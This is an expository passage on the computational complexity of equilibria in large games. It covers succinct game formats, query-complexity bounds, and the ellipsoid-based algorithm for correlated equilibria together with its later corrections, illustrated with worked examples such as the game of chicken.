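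The proof first shows that players rarely have regrets even with full hindsight. This is not enough, because partial information can cause regret more often than full information. In Kalai's example, a parent who has not insured a child's car will probably never learn of an accident, but will worry whenever the child is late home. But since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player who expects to gain more than ε + ζ from deviating must have a chance greater than ζ of gaining more than ε in hindsight. If such hindsight gains have probability at most ρ, the probability that she expects to gain more than ε + ζ is at most ρ/ζ. For all n players the bound is nρ/ζ, which still shrinks exponentially as n grows because ρ does.

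Kalai needs only a weak form of anonymity, since he too allows different types of player, such as buyers and sellers. But he also requires payoffs to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the proportions of players of each type making each choice changes payoffs only slightly. Suppose one player is an expert who picks the computer she prefers, while everyone else wants to match her choice without knowing it. In the simultaneous game, the others can only guess, and their expected payoff is 1/2. If they see her choice first, they all copy it and their expected payoff rises to 1, however many of them there are. We can treat the expert as a separate type, but then a vanishing fraction of the population determines everyone's payoff, which violates continuity.

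For Kalai, adding players makes an equilibrium more reliable. Kalai did not discuss the length of the payoff table. According to *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, the economics literature on anonymous games usually assumes a continuum of players. Milchtaich came closest to the later algorithmic questions when he counted the steps of his construction, which Daskalakis and Papadimitriou cite as a polynomial-time greedy algorithm. He did not compare the number of steps with the size of the game's description. Describing one of his games takes n × s × n numbers, more than the number of steps in his construction.

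## The argument that only succinct games are computationally meaningful, 2001 to 2008

In 2001 Michael Kearns, Michael Littman and Satinder Singh proposed graphical games, in which the players form a network and each cares only about what her neighbours do. Such a game can have a manageable description even with thousands of players. Computer scientists soon proposed other formats for large games, and by 2007 some of them held that a large game without a short description poses no meaningful computational problem. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden give the reasons for this view in their 2008 article, which grew out of two conference papers from 2005.

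### From markets to the length of the input

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden admit that several game theorists cannot understand why anyone would want algorithms for computing equilibria. They answer that, on most interpretations of an equilibrium, either the players or an outsider must compute it at some point. They see no clear reason why a machine could not efficiently simulate a group of people doing this, and they quote Kamal Jain: "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market."

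Markets, auctions and networks usually have many participants, but most algorithmic research had dealt with two-player games. With many players, some problems become easy by the usual standards, but "for the wrong reason". The length of the input grows exponentially with the number of players, so an algorithm whose running time also grows exponentially with that number can count as fast.

Their example is the correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A trusted intermediary draws a combination of strategies from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player her own strategy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. A traffic light works like this when it shows one driver green and the other red. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the intermediary draws each player's strategy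 independently.

These conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the combinations, so linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the length of the payoff table. The café game has eight unknown probabilities and six inequalities, two for each neighbour. With a hundred neighbours, it would have 200 inequalities but about 1.27 × 10³⁰ unknowns. No computer could run the method on a game that large, but it still counts as a polynomial-time algorithm because the payoff table is even longer.

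The way a game is described can also change the computational complexity of a problem. Given the explicit table, an algorithm can look for a pure equilibrium by checking every combination of actions, which takes time polynomial in the length of the table. But for graphical games in which at most four others affect each player, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, credit this result to a 2003 paper by Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello.

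Papadimitriou and Roughgarden conclude that if a problem is important, the description of a typical instance "cannot require an astronomical number of bits", so the multiplayer games worth studying must have short descriptions. In 2007 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou made this point in a parenthesis, writing that "arguably, succinct games are the only multiplayer games that are computationally meaningful". They were right to include "arguably", because the conclusion depends on a judgment about which problems are important.

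### What makes a game succinct

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden define a succinct game by a set I of valid descriptions, which an algorithm must be able to recognize quickly, and two polynomial-time algorithms, T and U. Given a description z, T returns the game's type, which is the number of players and the number of strategies each has. Given z, a player p and a strategy for every player, U returns p's payoff.

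For an anonymous game, z can be the short table of payoffs. Given the café's table, T returns three players with two strategies each. To find Ann's payoff when she and Ben go and Cleo stays, U counts one other guest and reads the 1 in Ann's row. The explicit table also satisfies the definition, since U can look up an entry. The saving comes from choosing a format whose descriptions are much shorter than the explicit table.

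A succinct game has polynomial type if the number of players and the number of strategies per player are at most polynomial in the length of the game's description, z. Some short descriptions fail this condition. Suppose a trip across town has 50 stretches, each with two parallel roads. A list of the 100 roads describes the network, but a driver can choose among 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, routes, too many for an algorithm to list. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden avoid this problem by requiring the description of a network game to list the permitted paths. They think that games with exponentially many strategies need radically different methods.

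Even two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, can become hard in this way. Linear programming solves them quickly when a table lists every payoff. But a short program may instead compute the payoffs from the two strategies' index numbers, which can have hundreds of digits. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues note in *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* that finding the exact payoff each player can guarantee is then EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. EXP-hard problems certainly have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas this is only widely believed of NP-hard and PPAD-complete problems.

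### What each format assumes

Each succinct format restricts what a player's payoff can depend on. The table below compares the formats for a hundred players with two strategies each.

| Class | What a player's payoff depends on | Payoffs needed | For n = 100, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit table | Everyone's choice | n × sⁿ | About 1.27 × 10³² |
| Polymatrix | Separate two-player games with each opponent, added up | n(n − 1)s² | 39,600 |
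| Anonymous | Her choice and how many opponents make each choice | n × s × C(n + s − 2, s − 1) | 20,000 |
| Graphical, d neighbours each | Her choice and her neighbours' choices | n × sᵈ⁺¹ | 1,600 if d = 3 |
| Congestion, one road per player | How many players use her road | n × s | 200 |
| Action-graph, shared strategies | Her choice and how many players make each related choice | Depends on the graph | At most 200 |

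The description of a graphical game grows exponentially with the number of neighbours each player has. Giving each player ten neighbours would require 204,800 payoffs, and if everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, the description is as long as the explicit table. A driver affected by traffic has all the other drivers as neighbours, so this format does not shorten the description of her payoffs.

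In a polymatrix game, each player plays a two-player game with every other player, uses the same strategy in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The café game does not fit this format. Cleo's payoff from going is 1 if both Ann and Ben go and 0 otherwise, which cannot be written as an amount that depends on Ann's choice plus an amount that depends on Ben's.

A congestion game's description is shortest when everyone on a road receives the same payoff. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden also consider scheduling games, in which players choose machines for their jobs and each waits until all the jobs on her machine are finished. Describing a game with a hundred jobs and two machines takes 200 numbers, one for each job on each machine. These games are not anonymous, because sharing a machine with a long job is worse than sharing it with a short one.

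Bhat and Leyton-Brown introduced action-graph games in 2004, using networks that connect strategies instead of players. Suppose a hundred ice-cream sellers choose among ten spots in a row on a beach, and each cares only about the number of sellers on her own spot and the ones next to it. If the sellers are otherwise alike, the format needs about 1.4 million payoffs, compared with about 3.9 × 10¹³ in the table for a general symmetric game of this size. The format can also describe graphical games if each player has her own strategies. In *On the complexity of Nash equilibria of action-graph games*, Daskalakis, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2012) describe the aim as a model that is as expressive as possible but still lets an algorithm find equilibria efficiently.

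Graphical and anonymous games became the standard examples of succinct games because they simplify a large game in opposite ways. In a graphical game, only a few specific players affect a player's payoff, while in an anonymous game all the others may affect it, but only through how many of them choose each strategy. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou were especially interested in anonymous games because these games capture important aspects of auctions, markets and Internet congestion.

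Graphical and anonymous games also seemed to differ in difficulty. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a graphical game is PPAD-complete even if each player has two strategies and is affected by at most three others. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou make any game anonymous by having each player also choose an identity and punishing those who choose a false one. This construction needs many strategies, so it does not show that anonymous games with few strategies are hard.

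### Most games have no short description

Any format can greatly shorten the descriptions of only a small fraction of games. Suppose there are three players with two strategies each and every payoff is 0 or 1. The explicit payoff table takes 24 bits, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible games. Different games need different descriptions, but there are only 32,767 strings of 14 bits or fewer. A format can therefore save ten or more bits on fewer than one game in 512. The same argument works for any number of players, and each further bit saved halves this limit.

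The short table for anonymous games avoids this limit because it can describe only anonymous games. It has 18 entries for three players, so 2¹⁸ of the 2²⁴ games are anonymous, or one in 64. With a hundred players, the anonymous share is a decimal with about 3.8 × 10³¹ zeros after the point. Requiring short descriptions therefore restricts the subject to a tiny fraction of all games, which is harmless only if the games that matter are in that fraction.

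Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, argue that most large games of practical interest have short descriptions. They add that this helps explain how people can reason about such games, since people understand payoffs through simple relationships rather than enormous lookup tables. Goldberg and Roth (2013), in *Bounds for the Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria*, likewise call the assumption of a short description "benign in practice".

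But payoffs that follow a simple rule do not always have a short description. Suppose Cleo likes company, so her payoff from going never falls when another neighbour joins, but she also cares who comes. With 99 other neighbours, there are about 5 × 10²⁸ groups of exactly 50. The rule still holds if her payoff is 0 for smaller groups, 1 for larger ones and either 0 or 1 for each group of 50. By the counting argument, most such preferences need a description of about 5 × 10²⁸ bits. Whether real players have such preferences is an empirical question.

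### When a short description is not enough

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates that computes an output from a string of zeros and ones. In the circuit games that Schoenebeck and Vadhan study, a circuit computes each player's payoff from everyone's choices. They observe that these games cover essentially any format in which an algorithm can compute payoffs efficiently. A short description is not enough to make a game manageable, since circuit games have one and are still less manageable than anonymous games.

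A game can have a short description and still have expected payoffs that are hard to compute when players use mixed strategies. Suppose a hundred neighbours each toss a fair coin to decide whether to go to the café. Dora gets 1/2 if she stays at home. If she goes, she gets 1 when the others' choices satisfy a certain logical formula and 0 otherwise. A small circuit can test the formula on any one combination of choices, but Dora's expected payoff from going is the number of combinations that satisfy it, divided by 2¹⁰⁰. Counting those combinations is #P-hard for formulas in general. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, and complexity theorists think it contains much harder problems than NP does.

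To choose well, Dora needs to know only whether more than half of the combinations satisfy the formula, not the exact count. Such majority questions define the class PP, and Rubinstein (2014) notes in *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* that computing an exact best response in a circuit game is PP-hard. So circuit games can have short descriptions and polynomial type, but they probably lack the polynomial expectation property, which requires that expected payoffs be computable in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm for correlated equilibria needs all three properties.

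Estimating expected payoffs is much easier. If an algorithm simulates the hundred coin tosses about 38,000 times, its estimate of Dora's payoff is within 0.01 of the true value with probability 99.9 per cent. More neighbours would not require more simulations. But finding an approximate equilibrium is still hard. Rubinstein proves that it is PPAD-hard to find a well-supported equilibrium with error 10⁻⁸ in circuit games with 10,000 strategies per player.

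Rubinstein admits that circuit games are "somewhat awkward", but extends the result to much simpler games, both graphical and polymatrix, in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014). The hardness again holds for some fixed error. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues later determined the largest error for which the problem stays hard in polymatrix games with two strategies, in *Pure-Circuit* (2022). The polynomial expectation property therefore does not guarantee a fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria, even approximate ones.

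Having few strategies does not make circuit games easy either. Schoenebeck and Vadhan can replace a player who has eight strategies with a tree of seven players who each choose left or right. Following their choices from the top of the tree leads to one of the original strategies. An ε-approximate equilibrium of the new game gives an equilibrium of the old one with error at most 3ε. Two-strategy circuit games are therefore at least as hard as graphical games with many strategies.

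### "The Game World Is Flat"

Daskalakis, Fabrikant and Papadimitriou (2006) prove in *The Game World Is Flat* that, for a wide range of succinct games, finding a Nash equilibrium for many players is no harder than for two, up to a polynomial increase in size. Their theorem applies to games of polynomial type whose expected payoffs an algorithm can compute in a polynomial number of additions, subtractions and multiplications, as long as the intermediate results stay bounded. An algorithm can translate any such game into a two-player game in polynomial time, then turn an equilibrium of the two-player game into a near-equilibrium of the original.

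Anonymous games with a fixed number of strategies satisfy the condition. The method from Dora's first visit to the café adds opponents one at a time using only additions, subtractions and multiplications, and every intermediate result is a probability. Graphical, polymatrix and congestion games also satisfy the condition. Circuit games in general do not appear to satisfy it, because this kind of calculation would also solve #P-hard counting problems.

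The translation uses small groups of extra players, called gadgets, whose payoffs force one player's equilibrium probability to equal, for example, the sum or product of two others. Connected gadgets can carry out the whole calculation of expected payoffs inside a graphical game. Each of a few representatives then chooses on behalf of many players who do not affect one another, and a further translation reduces the number of representatives to two.

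The theorem places the search for near-equilibria of all these games in PPAD. Daskalakis, Fabrikant and Papadimitriou considered this essentially good news, because algorithms for two-player games often work well in practice, though they thought their translation was too complex to be of immediate use. But the theorem does not show that every class of succinct games is as hard as two-player games. Proving that a class is this hard requires translating two-player games into games of that class, and nobody had done this for anonymous games with a fixed number of strategies.

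### Algorithms that never read the table

The strongest objection to the argument from input length is that an algorithm can query individual payoffs as it needs them instead of reading a whole payoff table. We can then measure its efficiency by the number of queries it makes. Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, consider it unreasonable to assume that anyone keeps an explicit representation of a large game's payoffs, even when a concise one exists. Researchers often have a computer simulation of a market or an auction, in which they can try a combination of strategies and see what each player earns. Fearnley and colleagues trace the query model to a 2009 blog post by Noam Nisan.

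A simulation is a program, so a game with a short and fast simulator is succinct in the sense of Papadimitriou and Roughgarden. The objection is more serious if the algorithm cannot assume anything about how the payoffs arise. In *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, Hart and Nisan (2013) examine this case for n players with two strategies each.

Finding an approximate correlated equilibrium takes surprisingly few queries. In each round, every player picks a strategy at random and then compares what each of her strategies would have earned against the others' choices. She becomes more likely to use those that would have earned more. After enough rounds, the record of play is probably close to a correlated equilibrium. For a hundred players and an error of 0.1, Hart and Nisan's bound is about 3.8 million queries on average, while the payoff table has about 10³² entries.

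The method works even though the underlying linear program has 2ⁿ unknowns. In a general linear program of that size, only one unknown may be able to satisfy the constraints, and an algorithm would have to check a large share of the coefficients to find it. The special structure of correlated equilibria lets an algorithm avoid this search, but only if the algorithm may both use randomness and return an approximate answer.

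| Type of correlated equilibrium | Randomized algorithm | Deterministic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | About n log n queries | Exponential in n |
| Exact | Exponential in n | Exponential in n |

Hart and Nisan prove that a deterministic algorithm needs exponentially many queries even for an error of 1/2. They also prove an exponential bound for randomized algorithms that find exact equilibria, counting both the queries and the combinations in the answer. The games they use for this second bound have payoffs whose number of digits is proportional to n. Babichenko and Barman (2013), in *Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium*, had already proved the bound for deterministic algorithms that find exact equilibria.

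The approximate, randomized case counts against Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's argument, because an algorithm can solve a meaningful problem about a hundred-player game even if the game has no short description. The other cases support their argument. An algorithm that can compute exact expected payoffs from a short description can find an exact correlated equilibrium in polynomial time without randomness. If it can only query payoffs for one combination of actions at a time, it might need to query all 2ⁿ combinations to learn one expected payoff.

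Finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium can take exponentially many queries, including for randomized algorithms. Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved this for well-supported ε-equilibria, for some fixed ε, even with two strategies per player. Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, extended the result to ordinary ε-approximate equilibria with a bound of 2 to the power of a constant times n/log n, where n is the number of players. Rubinstein then removed the logarithm, so reading all 2ⁿ combinations of strategies is optimal up to the constant in the exponent.

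Babichenko's proof starts with a function f that turns one list of n numbers between 0 and 1 into another, and uses it to build a game with two groups of n players. Each player in the first group does best by choosing the same number as her partner in the second. Each player in the second group does best by choosing the matching number in f(a), where a is the first group's list. In a near-equilibrium, the two groups choose nearly the same list, and f hardly changes it. An algorithm that finds a near-equilibrium therefore also finds an approximate fixed point of f. Babichenko uses functions whose fixed point lies at the end of a long hidden path through an n-dimensional cube.

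These bounds describe what happens as n grows and give little information about games with a hundred players. With two strategies per player, Babichenko's bound is 2^(n/22170) for an error of about 7 × 10⁻⁸, so it doesn't reach a thousand queries until there are more than 220,000 players. With 3,609 strategies per player, the exponent improves to roughly n/6. Babichenko acknowledges that the constants are poor.

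Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, show that players must exchange exponentially many bits to find an approximate equilibrium, even if each player already knows her entire payoff function. The problem therefore remains hard even if no single algorithm has to collect everyone's payoffs, as one might argue is the case in a market. The bound holds even if a small fraction of the players may act arbitrarily. It is closer than the query bounds to Jain's remark about the market, because it applies to any method the players could use to reach an equilibrium by communicating with each other.

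Goldberg and Roth prove that a short description reduces the number of queries even if the algorithm isn't given the description. Suppose the algorithm is given only the description's format and a maximum length of p bits, which leaves about 2ᵖ candidate games. It constructs a game in which each payoff is the median over the remaining candidates and computes an equilibrium of that game. It then samples combinations of choices from this equilibrium, changes one player's choice at a time and queries the real payoffs. If they match the constructed game's payoffs, the equilibrium is probably a near-equilibrium of the real game too. If one differs, it rules out at least half of the remaining candidates, which can happen at most about p times.

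For a hundred players with two strategies each, an error of 0.1 and descriptions of 20,000 bits, their bound is about 1.7 billion queries. Babichenko's lower bound doesn't apply, because most of the games in that proof have no short description. But the general method has to handle up to 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so it reduces the number of queries but not the computing time. Rubinstein's theorem about circuit games implies that no method can be fast for all succinct games unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm.

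Some large games without short descriptions also need few queries. In a Lipschitz game, one player's change of strategy can alter anyone else's payoff by at most a small amount λ. Most such games have no short description, since each entry in the payoff table can independently be 1/2 or 1/2 + λ. But *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) reports that with n players, two strategies each and λ = 1/n, a randomized algorithm can find an equilibrium with error 1/8 using a number of queries that grows only as the logarithm of n. If every player tosses a fair coin instead, the error can be as large as 1/2. The 2007 statement by Daskalakis and Papadimitriou is therefore too strong for games in which no single player affects the others much and an approximate equilibrium is enough.

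## Correlated equilibria from short descriptions, 2005 to 2026

Graphical and polymatrix games have short descriptions, but finding their Nash equilibria is PPAD-hard. Finding a correlated equilibrium is much easier. Papadimitriou published the basic algorithm in 2005, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden extended it to almost every kind of succinct game then known. The algorithm requires conditions beyond a short description, and later results show how much these conditions matter.

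### The game of chicken

Two drivers speed towards a junction from different streets, and each can stop or go. The table gives driver 1's payoff first.

| | Driver 2 stops | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 stops | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Driver 1 goes | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

An intermediary draws one of the four combinations and privately tells each driver whether to stop or go. Let a be the probability that both are told to stop, b that only driver 2 is told to go, c that only driver 1 is told to go, and d that both are told to go.

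If driver 1 hears "stop", driver 2 has heard "stop" or "go" in the proportion a to b. Up to a common factor, her expected payoff is 4a + b if she stops and 5a if she goes, so she obeys if b ≥ a. If she hears "go", her expected payoff is 5c if she goes and 4c + d if she stops, again up to a common factor, so she obeys if c ≥ d. The same reasoning for driver 2 gives c ≥ a and b ≥ d. The distribution is therefore a correlated equilibrium exactly when b and c are each at least as large as both a and d.

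If both drivers toss coins independently, all four probabilities are 1/4, which is a Nash equilibrium with a total payoff of 5. A traffic light that picks one driver at random to go has b = c = 1/2 and a total of 6. The highest total in any correlated equilibrium is 20/3, with a = b = c = 1/3. A driver told to stop then thinks the other is equally likely to stop or go, so she would gain nothing by going.

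In general, a distribution x is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player p and every pair of her strategies i and j,

Σₜ [uₚ(i, t) − uₚ(j, t)] × x(i, t) ≥ 0,

where t runs over all combinations of the opponents' strategies. Since there is one unknown for every combination of strategies, even writing down a solution could take exponentially many numbers. A fast algorithm must instead return a short recipe for drawing the players' strategies. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's recipe is a weighted list of independent mixed strategies. The intermediary picks one entry from the list and then draws each player's strategy independently, as that entry prescribes.

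### Running the ellipsoid method against hope

The algorithm starts from a linear program that maximizes the sum of the unknowns x under the inequalities above, without requiring the sum to be 1. If the game has a correlated equilibrium, we can scale it up indefinitely, so the sum has no maximum. Otherwise the maximum is 0.

Every linear program has a dual, in which unknowns and constraints exchange roles. The sum above is unbounded exactly when the dual has no solution. The dual has one unknown yₚ(i, j) for each player p and pair of strategies i and j. Roger Myerson interpreted this unknown as the player's tendency to switch from i to j. The dual also has one constraint for every combination of strategies. Each constraint requires that the players' gains from switching, each multiplied by the player's tendency to make that switch, add up to at least 1.

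Suppose that in the game of chicken, driver 1 switches from stopping to going at rate 1 and back at rate 3, while driver 2 switches from stopping to going at rate 1 and back at rate 2. When both stop, each would gain 1 by going, so the total is 1 + 1 = 2. The other combinations give the following totals.

| Driver 1, driver 2 | Total gain from switching | Probability in the steady states |
|---|---|---|
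| Stop, stop | 2 | 1/2 |
| Stop, go | −3 | 1/4 |
| Go, stop | −4 | 1/6 |
| Go, go | 5 | 1/12 |

Two of the totals are below 1, so these tendencies do not solve the dual. With a hundred players, checking every combination would take too long, but we can use a shortcut to show that some constraint must fail. We treat each player's tendencies as a Markov chain, a random process that jumps between states at fixed rates, and compute its steady state, the long-run share of time in each state. Driver 1 leaves "go" at three times the rate she leaves "stop", so in the steady state she stops with probability 3/4. Driver 2 stops with probability 2/3. If they choose independently with these probabilities, the average total gain is 2/2 − 3/4 − 4/6 + 5/12 = 0.

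The average is zero whatever the payoffs and tendencies. Switching in the steady state leaves the player's own probabilities unchanged, and the others choose independently of her, so her expected payoff cannot change. The average could not be zero if every total were at least 1, so the dual has no solution. This proves, without using Nash's theorem, that every game has a correlated equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden adapted this argument from a 1989 proof by Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler.

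To turn the proof into an algorithm, they run the ellipsoid method on the dual. The method keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that would contain a solution if one existed. At each step it finds a constraint that the centre violates, cuts away the part of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of that constraint and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. It needs only one violated constraint at a time, so it can handle exponentially many constraints. Here the violated constraint is the average of the constraints under the steady states.

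The dual has no solution, so the ellipsoid shrinks until it is too small to contain one. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden knew this would happen, and named their method "ellipsoid against hope". Its polynomially many steps produce a useful list of steady states. The averaged constraints from these steps should already be impossible to satisfy together. Taking the dual again gives a small linear program whose unknowns are the weights on the steady states, and its solution gives a correlated equilibrium.

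### Where expected payoffs enter

The small program has a coefficient for each inequality and each entry on the list. The coefficient is the probability that the player chooses i, multiplied by the difference between her expected payoffs from i and j when the others mix independently. The algorithm needs the polynomial expectation property here because that property provides a fast method for computing expected payoffs from the game's description. Two calls to that method give each coefficient.

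Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that every succinct game with this property and polynomial type has a polynomial-time algorithm for sampling from a correlated equilibrium. In anonymous and congestion games, we can compute the expected payoffs by adding opponents one at a time. In a polymatrix game, we add up the expected payoffs of the separate two-player games. In a graphical game, we sum over only the choices of a few neighbours.

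Players can also approach a correlated equilibrium by adjusting their strategies over many rounds of play. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden estimate that each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the number of rounds by more than ten, whereas the ellipsoid method's running time is polynomial in the number of digits.

In 2008, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden did not know whether their method covered a variant of polymatrix games in which each player receives the maximum payoff from her two-player games instead of the sum. They expected difficulty because the expectation of a maximum is not generally the maximum of the expectations. Dai (2025), in *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games*, showed that these games have the polynomial expectation property, so the method covers them.

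Suppose Dora gets 3 or 0 from her game with Ann, with equal probability, and independently 2 or 1 from her game with Ben, also with equal probability. We go through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest. The maximum is 3 with probability 1/2. It is 2 if Ben's game gives 2 and Ann's gives less, which has probability 1/4, and 1 with the remaining probability 1/4. The expected maximum is 2.25. The probability that every other game gives less is a product of separate probabilities, so with n players and s strategies each, one pass covers only about n × s payoffs for each of Dora's strategies.

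Dai also notes that the property fails, unless P = NP, if an arbitrary logical formula combines the results of the two-player games. But a correlated equilibrium might still be easy to find in a game without the property. If an algorithm can quickly check whether a proposed mixture is a correlated equilibrium, and return a violated inequality if it is not, the ellipsoid method can use that algorithm to find an equilibrium. Dai knows of no natural game where such a check is easy but computing expected payoffs is hard.

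### A flaw in the arithmetic

In 2010 Noah Stein, Pablo Parrilo and Asuman Ozdaglar found that the algorithm can fail to return an exact correlated equilibrium. The ellipsoid method rules out a solution once the ellipsoid shrinks below a certain size, which depends on how many digits the constraints contain. The averaged constraints need more digits than the original ones, so an ellipsoid too small to contain a solution to the original constraints might still contain a solution to the averaged ones, in which case the final step fails.

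Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had seen this danger and tried to avoid it by rounding. Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar used a symmetric game with three players, two strategies and rational payoffs to show that rounding was not enough. The game's only correlated equilibrium that mixes symmetric independent strategies has irrational probabilities, so an algorithm that looks for a rational mixture of this kind must fail. They also modified the algorithm to find an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden acknowledged the flaw that year.

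An approximate answer is less satisfactory here than for Nash equilibria, because linear inequalities with rational coefficients that have a solution always have a rational one. Jiang and Leyton-Brown found a way to compute an exact correlated equilibrium. If the average total gain is 0, at least one combination has a total of 0 or less and therefore violates an original constraint. Using this constraint instead of the average avoids the extra digits.

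To find such a combination without trying them all, they fix the players' strategies one at a time and never let the average rise above zero. In the game of chicken, if driver 1 stops, the average over driver 2's choices is 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3. If driver 1 goes, it is −2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 5 = −1, so they choose "go" for driver 1. The total is then −4 if driver 2 stops and 5 if she goes, so they choose "stop" for driver 2, which gives a total below the required 1. With more players, the polynomial expectation property lets them compute each average quickly.

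The result is an exact correlated equilibrium that uses few combinations of strategies. With a hundred players and two strategies each, it uses at most 201 of about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible combinations, so the intermediary can draw one from a list. But the method is not practical as it stands. For a game of this size with whole-number payoffs up to 10, Jiang and Leyton-Brown's bound on the number of ellipsoid steps is about 3 × 10¹⁷, although they did not try to make it tight.

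They also fixed a method by Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour for players who each know only their own payoffs. A coordinator runs the ellipsoid method, announces the mixed strategies it produces and asks each player for the coefficients that depend on her payoffs. The players reach an exact correlated equilibrium after exchanging a polynomial number of bits. By contrast, Babichenko and Rubinstein's bound for approximate Nash equilibria is exponential.

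### The best correlated equilibrium of an anonymous game

A game can have many correlated equilibria, and an intermediary usually wants a good one, such as the one with the highest total payoff. With the whole payoff table, finding a good equilibrium is no harder than finding an arbitrary one, because linear programming can maximize any weighted sum of the players' payoffs. For succinct games, the steady-state argument no longer works once the program has such an objective. The ellipsoid method may then have to decide whether any combination of actions has a total payoff above a given threshold, which is NP-hard in many formats.

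Anonymous games avoid this difficulty. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden give an explicit linear program about as long as the short payoff table. Its unknowns are xₚ(a, h), the probability that player p receives the recommendation a and her opponents form the histogram h, and z(k), the probability that all n players form the histogram k. The constraints below use kₐ for the number of players who choose a in k, and k − a for the histogram with one of those players removed.

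| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Σₕ [uₚ(a, h) − uₚ(b, h)] × xₚ(a, h) ≥ 0 for all p, a and b | No player gains by choosing b when she hears a |
| Σₐ xₚ(a, k − a) = z(k) for all p and k | Each player's probabilities agree with those of the whole group |
| Σₚ xₚ(a, k − a) = kₐ × z(k) for all k and a | On average, the right number of players hear a |
| Σₖ z(k) = 1, with no negative unknowns | The histogram probabilities form a distribution |

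The second and third rows include only strategies with kₐ > 0. With a hundred players and two strategies, the program has 20,101 unknowns and 10,501 constraints, not counting the requirement that no unknown is negative. Any polynomial-time method for linear programming can solve it, so the ellipsoid method is unnecessary.

The second and third constraints prevent contradictions between the players' probabilities. Suppose each of two players is certain that they will go and the other will stay. Each player's expectation makes sense on its own, but they cannot both be right. The third constraint excludes this case because both players would be told to go, while the histogram has only one player going.

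Solving the program gives probabilities for histograms, but the intermediary still has to tell each person what to do. In the café game, the highest total payoff in a correlated equilibrium is 7/4. The equilibrium in which Ann always goes while Ben and Cleo toss coins achieves this total, as does the one with Ann and Ben swapped. Choosing between these two equilibria with a coin gives the same total and treats Ann and Ben alike. Three people then go with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/2 and one with probability 1/4.

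Suppose the intermediary draws the histogram with two places for people who go and one for a person who stays. The solution of the linear program gives each person the following probabilities of filling each place.

| | First "go" place | Second "go" place | "Stay" place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Ben | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Cleo | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Each row adds up to 1 because of the program's second constraint, and each column because of the third. We cannot draw a place for each person independently, since two people might get the same one. But Garrett Birkhoff proved that any square table of this kind is a weighted average of perfect matchings, which assign each person a different place. Here we can keep Cleo at home with probability 1/2, Ann with probability 1/4 and Ben with probability 1/4. For n players, at most n² matchings suffice, and an algorithm can find them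 in polynomial time.

Different sets of matchings can produce the same table, but which set is used does not affect anyone's incentives, because a player cares only about her own strategy and the histogram, and the table fixes the probabilities of both. If Ann also cared whether Ben in particular was there, the table would omit information she needed.

### Where the best equilibrium is hard to find

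Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found one other large class of games in which the best correlated equilibrium is easy to compute, namely graphical games whose networks are close to trees. Sham Kakade and colleagues had proved this for trees in 2003. For general graphical games, polymatrix games, congestion games and scheduling games, finding a correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard.

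Most of the proofs build a game in which all players can get their highest possible payoff at once only if a hard puzzle has a solution. If such an outcome exists, it is a correlated equilibrium, since no player could gain by deviating. Otherwise, every distribution over outcomes gives a lower total payoff. An algorithm that finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff would therefore solve the puzzle.

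For graphical games, the puzzle is a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Each variable has a player who chooses true or false and always gets 0. Each clause has a player who names one of the clause's three variables and gets 1 if that variable's value satisfies the clause. All the clause players can get 1 at once exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Each variable appears in at most five clauses, so every player has at most five neighbours and the game's description is short.

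Suppose we have 3m objects and a collection of r sets of three, and want to choose m sets that cover every object exactly once. We can turn this problem into a congestion game by making each set a player, who can take her three objects or use a common bypass. An object costs 1 to a player who takes it alone and 2 to each player who shares it. The bypass costs 3 if at most r − m players use it and 4 otherwise. Every player has a cost of 3 exactly when m players take their objects and none of their sets overlap. If each player of a congestion game instead chooses just one resource from a common list, the game is symmetric and the linear program above applies.

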